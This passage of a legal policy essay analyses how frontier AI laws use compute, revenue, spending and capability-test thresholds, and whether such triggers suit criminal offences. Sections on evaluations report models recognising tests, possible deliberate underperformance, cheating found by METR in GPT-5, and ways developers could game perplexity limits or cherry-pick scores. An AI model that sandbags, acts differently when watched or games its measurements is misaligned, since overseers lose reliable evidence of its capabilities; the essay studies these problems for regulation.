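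A developer could also split a training run across several cloud companies or countries without telling anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing rules rely on developers to report their own figures, with no independent technical check. Each cloud company's billing records show only the compute that company supplied. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become common.

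### How many models are over each line

In mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and could not rule out another 22. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. Developers often publish too little for outsiders to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI estimated some figures from test scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, for example, used 10^24 operations but scored like a model that had used 4.6 times as many.

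*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models over the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, 81 of them over 10^26. Its growth rates imply about 45 models over 10^25 at the end of 2025 and 77 at the end of 2026. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, it would therefore have about as many models to supervise at the end of 2028 as it would under the current threshold at the end of 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

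### Proposed repairs

The Commission can already change the 10^25 threshold without a new Act. California's Legislature kept more control. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust its scope, according to a legislative analysis. Under the final text, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. It must consider how soon developers can tell whether they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

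Regulators also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while limited staff to examine models are a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 for the EU, with reviews twice a year. They also discuss a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Company B's 10^27 run as the largest, the threshold would be 10^26. If Company B then trained a model with 3×10^27, the threshold would rise to 3×10^26 and Lab A's existing model would no longer be covered, although it would be no safer than before. This would be a bad rule for a criminal offence, since one company's liability would depend on what a competitor did, perhaps in secret.

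Lowering the compute threshold covers more of the models that were trained efficiently, but it also covers more developers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10^24 FLOP as the most cautious of the options it compares, and warns of unnecessary burdens. Collective D would be right at that threshold.

A statute could also include anti-avoidance wording. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that this clause was meant to stop the law from becoming obsolete. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, narrowing the definition. Pistillo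 and Villalobos would instead adjust the compute count, for example by allowing for a saving of up to ten times when a developer reuses a model. A multiplier is easier to apply than a judgement about performance, but "up to" is too vague for a criminal statute. The statute would have to fix a figure for each technique, and those figures would soon be out of date.

### Compute in a criminal offence

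A developer that knows the formula can tell whether an offence will apply to it before it spends much money. This partly answers Meta's complaint about the Italian law, because the developer would know that it was covered, though not which precautions were enough. Compute is also harder to manipulate than headcount once a model exists, because Lab A could dismiss half its staff but couldn't undo its training run.

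Training compute suits criminal law less well when a model is close to the threshold. If exceeding 10^26 operations were part of the offence, prosecutors would normally have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and an estimate of 1.1×10^26 with a 30% margin of error would not be enough. A statute could reduce the problem by prescribing one method of calculation and requiring developers to keep chip logs and records of their estimates. It should also set out how to treat a developer that made an honest mistake. Any reduction in the threshold should apply only to models whose training starts afterwards. Otherwise, people could become criminally liable for training runs that were outside the offence when they began.

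The more serious objection is that a developer just under the threshold could ignore an obvious danger without committing an offence. Speed limits are similarly arbitrary, but speed is much more closely connected to the harm than training compute is. I would therefore not use compute to decide who can commit the offence.

The threshold could instead decide who has to prepare in advance and which defences are available. A developer above 10^26 would have to test its model before release. Only a developer below that line could argue, as a defendant can under section 199, that it was reasonable to have no procedures at all. Collective D might succeed with this argument if its model was weak, but a company that had distilled a much stronger model would have to explain why it had not tested what the distilled model had learned.

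## Revenue and spending tiers in US frontier AI laws

American lawmakers have mostly combined training compute with a second test. California, New York and a bipartisan bill in Congress all base that test on a company's revenue, or on its revenue and AI spending together, and reserve the heaviest duties for developers that meet both tests. How these laws treat Lab A, which has spent $1.5 billion on AI but earns $20 million a year, depends on whether they count AI spending as well as revenue.

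### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days about any "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The law protects staff who assess these risks if they report them.

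A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model, protects the model from theft and responds to incidents. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments, and every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

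The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September hearing, describes it as a penalty on large frontier developers. On that reading, Lab A would owe the basic duties but would not risk this penalty by ignoring them. Company B takes in $1 million of revenue about every 26 minutes.

The revenue threshold was $100 million until late in the bill's passage. Committee staff wrote that legislators raised it "to address opposition concerns", along with other concessions such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. The staff did not say who had asked for the higher figure. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the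 Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted further amendments and objected to having a revenue threshold at all. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", because small companies can build dangerous models. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised its exemption for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models.

Lab A would have been below either figure. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill, objects, as the trade groups do, that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". It also warns that the revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, and that about 9,100 American companies have sales above $500 million. The revenue point is weaker, since the law applies to a bank or retailer only if it trains a frontier model.

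The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Lab A rented 50,000 chips for 94 days, which costs about $226 million at $2 an hour per chip, so that version would have covered it. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue, which leaves Lab A out of the upper tier. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. The Act, which takes effect in January 2027, still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and treats universities separately.

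The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill lists Illinois's SB 315 as a frontier-safety statute, along with the California and New York laws. Three states have enacted such laws, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has three tiers and counts spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer must have had, over the previous 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. The duties accumulate:

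| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Large | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does; register with the department and pay a fee; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
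| Very large | Hire a verifier licensed by the department to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months; respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days |

Most of these rules carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A violation lasting 20 days could therefore cost Lab A a year's revenue. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

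The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking such an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A wilful breach is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both.

The spending definition avoids a problem with the British fraud offence, whose asset test treats a lab that buys computers differently from one that rents them. The bill counts money paid for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company records it. But money spent on safety testing also counts, so a careful developer reaches the threshold slightly sooner.

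The department would apply the test on the first day of every month. After the first year following enactment, a developer that crossed the threshold would have 90 days to publish its framework, whereas Lab A could remain exempt from the British test for eighteen months after growing. But because of the 36-month window, a lab that spent $1.2 billion on a model and then cut back would leave the large tier three years later, even if people were still using the model.

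The table assumes that both companies' revenue has been steady for three years:

| | Lab A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developer only | Large frontier developer |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Below the $500 million line | Above the $500 million line |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large: $60 million revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Very large: $60 billion revenue, $15 billion spending |

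Lower revenue could easily change Lab A's tier in the federal bill. If its revenue had instead grown from $5 million to $12 million and then $20 million, its three-year total would be $37 million, and it would fall into the lowest tier despite having spent the same $1.5 billion.

Officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms let a lab train a dangerous model with 5×10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to that lab. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes letting officials move the compute threshold in either direction and adding test scores as another criterion for coverage. He is right about civil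 reporting duties. For a criminal offence, there is a good argument for the one-way power, because it leaves the decision to make more companies liable to elected legislators.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A state offence of failing to prevent harm might still be allowed, since it would punish the harm rather than a failure to disclose, audit or report.

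The FRONTIER Act has not become law. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

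### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher who later worked at the White House, has made the fullest case for attaching duties to companies instead of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a fixed threshold for models will in time cover ordinary ones, and with them smaller firms that cannot afford to comply. Companies are also much more stable to regulate than models, which developers update almost weekly, making it hard to say when a new one exists.

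Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that some of the worst risks do not come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was meant to stop a dangerous release. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Their example is a company with a very capable AI agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

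They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because its failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer's later conduct does not normally make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. A widely used AI service is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on constant monitoring and on how quickly the company responds to new attacks.

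Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no revenue test. The rule would cover Company B, which spends about $5 billion a year. Lab A's spending of $1.5 billion over three years averages $500 million a year, so the rule would not cover it unless more than $1 billion of that fell in a single year. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration, but it shows that a spending threshold set too high can miss Lab A.

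Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument supports company-wide duties better than it supports a company-size trigger. A failure-to-prevent offence already judges a company's procedures as a whole, so a jury could consider stolen training methods and poor vetting whichever trigger the law used. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine a compute trigger with company-wide duties, and call this a sensible intermediate step.

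They also take seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the leaders, and admit they have no very good answer to it. They are more confident about avoidance. A lab might divide its spending among several companies, but courts can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few leading developers that such a scheme would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by combining affiliates' figures, but its definition is poorly drafted. Read literally, it covers only control "through an intermediary", which could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

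### Why spending is the better measure

DeepSeek, which the trade groups in California cited, is an imperfect example because DeepSeek-V2 was far below the compute line, so no revenue test would have mattered. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, fits the objection more closely. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without having a product to sell. It had not disclosed its compute use, so it may not have been a frontier developer. But if it had trained a model above 10^26 operations, California would have put it in the lower tier with Lab A, because investment is not revenue.

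Revenue arrives too late to identify such a company. A developer earns it by selling access to a model, but thieves can steal the model and staff can misuse it before the first sale. Spending, like compute, comes before the model, but it also covers data, salaries and failed experiments, which help to make a developer capable. It also better indicates what a company like Lab A can afford, and it excludes unrelated revenue such as a retailer's grocery sales.

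In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, said that tying coverage to AI investment would spare smaller innovators. But the bill also has a revenue test, so a lab that had spent $10 billion and not yet sold anything would be in neither upper tier. King points out this gap for very large developers and suggests that passing either test should be enough. That would close the gap, but a retailer with $5 billion of revenue that trained a single frontier model would then need the same licensed verifier as Company B. Dropping the revenue test would be simpler.

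Spending thresholds have weaknesses too. A company that uses the same computers to train models and serve customers has to divide the cost between the two, and it can choose a division that suits it. Cheaper training and distillation also make spending thresholds less reliable, as they do compute thresholds. These are good reasons to use spending only to decide how much outside checking a developer needs.

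### Civil tiers and criminal guilt

Most of these duties are about disclosure, and the usual sanction is a civil penalty. ARI complained that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. The FRONTIER Act would come closer, because a licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. But the bill sets no penalty for a very large developer whose safeguards are judged inadequate, though it does penalise one for failing to hire the verifier, cooperate or respond. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary, who can issue an emergency order.

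The test for adequate safeguards also differs from a procedures defence, because the verifier asks whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. With 200 million users, Company B could claim far larger benefits than Lab A for an equally dangerous model, so the larger company might pass with weaker safeguards.

Lawmakers could set these thresholds generously because a company just below one avoids only an audit or a published document, not criminal liability for a disaster. The only crime in the FRONTIER Act concerns emergency orders and does not use the revenue and spending tiers. An order can bind any frontier developer, and anyone who knowingly helps it break the order, whatever they earn or spend. The order must describe the restrictions it imposes, so a defendant could not easily complain, as Meta did, that nobody had said what was required.

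The tiers would be more useful as guidance on what form procedures should take. A court might expect Company B to have had an outside expert judge its safeguards, but accept a yearly audit from Lab A. The statute should then state that meeting a tier's requirements is evidence of adequate procedures, not proof. Otherwise Lab A could answer a charge by pointing out that the law had never required it to find out whether its safeguards worked.

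## Capability evaluations as a trigger, and legal certainty

Compute, revenue and spending are indirect signs that a model might be dangerous. A capability trigger relies on more direct evidence, a test of what the model can do. It would cover Lab A because of its model's abilities, whatever the lab earns, and would also cover a much cheaper model with the same abilities. But abilities are hard to measure. The European Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, whereas two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

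### From a test result to stronger safeguards

The developer first runs a capability evaluation, such as a set of hacking tasks, and compares the result with a cut-off fixed in advance. If the result exceeds the cut-off, the developer has to put stronger safeguards in place before going further.

Leading developers already use capability evaluations voluntarily to trigger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work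 out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and went ahead with the release.

The Critical level is defined in words, so staff have to judge from many test results whether a model fits it. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic science education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, small groups drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 averaged 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet.

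Anthropic activated the protections as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, because it could not rule this out as it had been able to for earlier models. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations and block help with weapons. Uncertainty was a good enough reason to take precautions, but a criminal court normally resolves doubt in the defendant's favour.

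Lawmakers have also tried to put capability into definitions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a broad definition alongside its compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes it as covering a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its safeguards blocked such uses.

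California considered something similar. The bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 listed "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Almost any model that writes code could assist in one. The final SB 53 instead has large frontier developers describe their own capability thresholds. This works for disclosure, but a criminal offence based on those thresholds would let each developer determine the scope of its own criminal liability. Lab A would not have to publish any thresholds.

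### Designation by the European Commission

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Either way, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act.

| Annex XIII criterion | When a developer can know the answer |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Before training |
| Size and quality of the training data | Before training, though quality is debatable |
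| Training compute, or its estimated cost, time or energy use | Before training, as an estimate |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Before training |
| Test results, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | After training |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | After release |
| Number of registered end users | After release |

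The Act gives the criteria no weights or passing scores, so a developer with a small but capable model cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate the model. The developer learns the answer in a formal decision addressed to it, which it can ask the EU's General Court to annul within two months. It can also ask the Commission to reassess the model, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission confirms the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

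Unlike a test score, a designation has a date and a named recipient. Those features are useful for a criminal offence because test scores are uncertain in several ways.

### A cut-off inside the margin of error

Suppose a regulator sets 100 tasks that resemble steps in building a weapon and requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete more than 60% of such tasks. Lab A's model completes 64. The tasks are only a sample of those the regulator could have chosen, so the score is an estimate of the model's true rate:

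standard error = √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 100) = 0.048

95% confidence interval = 64% ± 1.96 × 4.8% ≈ 55% to 73%

The cut-off is inside the interval. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would complete 64 or more tasks about a quarter of the time. To get a lower bound above 60% from a score of 64%, the regulator would need about 550 tasks, and experts would have to write and check each one.

A developer could also exploit this noise. If the model's true rate is 64%, it has about a 17% chance of scoring below 60 on one such test. If Lab A ran three separate tests and reported only the lowest score, the chance of that score being below 60 would be 44%. The statute would have to specify which test counts, or require the developer to report them all.

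Real intervals can be much wider. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test set has few very long tasks, and for many of them METR estimated how long people would need instead of timing them. Composite scores have narrower intervals. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 on an index that combines many tests, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. But a legal threshold of 155 would fall inside that interval, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above it.

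A model's estimated capability can also change when the test changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an update that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The intervals around the estimates narrowed, but the estimates for existing models also shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. If a statute set a cut-off based on such estimates, a model could cross it because of an update to the test, even if nobody had altered the model.

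### Effort, refusals and models that recognise tests

A larger set of tasks reduces sampling error, but it does not correct for testers' failure to draw out what the model can do. Outside testers often have less time and access than determined users. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's 2024 release, argues that the UK government's AI Safety Institute had only shallow access to it. Evaluators with such limited access could miss dangerous abilities that users later find with better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters.

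Models trained to refuse dangerous requests create a further problem, because a refusal can hide an ability. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, according to a passage from its September system card quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. That commentary suggests that this adjustment may have caused the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores. Suppose Lab A's model completes 40 tasks, refuses 25 and fails 35. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 53% if testers leave them out, and 65% if they count as successes. If the cut-off were 60%, Lab A's duties would depend on how testers scored refusals.

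A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned about this and includes a section on models that reason about how graders will mark them. An update to the card cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

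Testers can look for deliberate underperformance, but they need the developer's help. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. A prosecutor would find this awkward, because the evidence that a test was reliable would come partly from the defendant.

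### METR's November report

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If Congress set a cut-off at 27 hours, the best models would reach around 270 hours a year later at that pace, and the cut-off would cover many ordinary models.

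The same growth makes testing more expensive. A person working 40 hours a week would need almost seven weeks for one 270-hour task, and METR needs several people to attempt each task to establish how long it takes. Many important abilities also cannot be tested with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This leaves a gap for a law about catastrophic harm, because planning an attack involves judgement as well as steps that a computer can mark.

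METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that even researchers with privileged access to Anthropic's information, and the company's own staff, were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A criminal court could order its disclosure, but a small developer wanting to compare its model with Anthropic's could not.

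### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, several leading AI researchers debated whether a single number, perplexity, could replace all these tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the correct token) over a test text. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

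On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a shared measure and published OpenAI's figures. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of the 13 models in OpenAI's data, found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the sudden change is a measurement artefact but doubts it, and reports that OpenAI admits its test data is small.

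OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

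Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A comparison of two OpenAI models supports his first point. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

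Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that the capability scores of models with the same perplexity still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov thinks it far from certain that this carries over to the leading labs, but if it did, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

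*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains how a developer could game the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z could be very capable, but it would give some real text a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that, but a less obvious version is easy to construct. Suppose a developer trains a model to assign a probability of one in ten billion to one token in every hundred, instead of the one in a hundred it would otherwise have assigned. The log-perplexity rises by 0.01 × ln(10^8), or about 0.18. If OpenAI's figures are also per token, that would hide more than a year of progress at the 2026 rate. The developer could then restore the missing ability with a little further training.

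Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party applies it, because they expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard over time. That is a fair answer for an agreement between companies but less convincing for a criminal offence, because a court cannot amend the rule halfway through a case. Larsen and colleagues also concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for example if a developer changes its tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or trains the model to predict several tokens at once. Either change could have a good technical reason, and a jury would have to decide whether that was the developer's real reason.

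### What criminal law requires

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU country, allows a criminal conviction only under law that was foreseeable at the time. *Cantoni v France* (1996) concerned a supermarket manager convicted of selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his argument that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. It held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that people can be expected to take special care over the risks of their professional activities.

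The decision helps a legislature that wants to use general words about AI, because developers are professionals and can afford advice. But the manager's lawyer could have read earlier French judgments about similar products, whereas no lawyer could tell Lab A whether its model's true success rate was above 60%, because that doubt is about a measurement, not the meaning of the law. *Cantoni* therefore supports a duty to take careful steps, which Lab A can plan, much better than an offence that depends on which side of a line the model turns out to be.

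American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Johnson v United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and then decide how much risk was enough. The Court objected to the combination of uncertainty about how to estimate the risk and uncertainty about how much risk was enough.

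An offence of releasing a model that "could pose a serious risk" without stronger safeguards would raise both questions, especially if it left the choice of tests open. It would still be easier to defend than the clause in *Johnson*, because the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct, and a jury would be judging the release of a particular model. Specifying a test and a numerical cut-off would almost completely resolve the vagueness objection, but it would not make the measurement more accurate.

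When the measurement is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The House of Lords considered when a defendant can bear it in *Sheldrake v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004). Sheldrake was drunk in charge of a parked car, and he could avoid conviction by proving that he was not likely to drive it. The judges upheld this rule because the danger was real and his own intentions were the best evidence. In a linked appeal about membership of a banned terrorist organisation, a majority refused to make the defendant prove that he had taken no part in its activities while it was banned, because an innocent person might be unable to prove that and would face up to ten years in prison. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that health and safety law could require an employer to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

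On this reasoning, it is acceptable to require a developer to prove that its procedures were adequate, because it chose them and has the records. Requiring it to prove that its model was below a cut-off is harder to justify, because it may not be able to find out whether it was. The table uses the 100-task test with a cut-off of 60% and assumes that nobody has any other evidence about the model.

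| Tasks completed | Rough chance that the true rate is above 60% | If prosecutors must prove that it is | If the developer must prove that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | One in three | Not proved | Developer succeeds |
| 64 | Four in five | Not proved | Developer fails |
| 72 | More than 99% | Probably proved | Developer fails |

English courts do not attach a percentage to proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a four-in-five chance that a model was above the threshold would clearly fall short. If prosecutors had to prove that it was, many developers whose models were above the threshold would escape conviction. Putting the burden on developers could instead lead to Lab A being convicted on a score of 62, even though its model was below the threshold.

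### Moving the crime to the testing

A legislature can avoid most of this by making it an offence not to test, or to lie about the results. Prosecutors would then need to prove facts that leave records, such as whether the developer ran a required test before release. The law could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test in every case, and could also set a timetable. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. If the fourfold rule were applied to raw compute and counted back from the end of Lab A's 94-day run, tests would fall on about days 6, 24 and 94.

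The weakness of using capability evaluations as a trigger is that a developer could run the tests badly. A regulator would need to publish rules on how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities, covering whether they may switch off safety filters, how they score refusals and how much run-time compute they use. Those rules would need frequent revision, but a developer could read the current version before it started. Published rules would also answer much of Meta's complaint that Italian developers cannot know which measures are enough.

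The offence would still not reach a developer that ran every test, saw alarming results and released the model without safeguards. In that case, a regulator could issue a notice requiring the developer to treat the model as dangerous and have specified safeguards in place by a set date. Only conduct after that date would be criminal. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act work similarly, and EU designation could serve the same purpose if a legislature attached a criminal penalty to it. The developer should be able to appeal, and the statute should specify whether a breach remains a crime if a court later cancels the notice.

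But notices are slow. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon of leading models would more than triple during the six months an EU provider must wait before asking for reassessment. A model may cause harm before any official has looked at it, and an agency with twenty staff cannot examine every release. Notices therefore work better for the few models a regulator already knows about, such as Company B's, than for a model that nobody outside Lab A has tested.

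Another approach is to judge the developer by what it knew when it released the model. If its staff had seen results well above the cut-off, it could hardly complain that the offence was unforeseeable. The US Supreme Court has accepted that requiring knowledge can reduce a law's vagueness. This approach protects an honest developer whose model has an ability that nobody had found, and it would also answer the Italian defence lawyers' concern about hindsight. On its own, though, it rewards a developer for not testing its model thoroughly.

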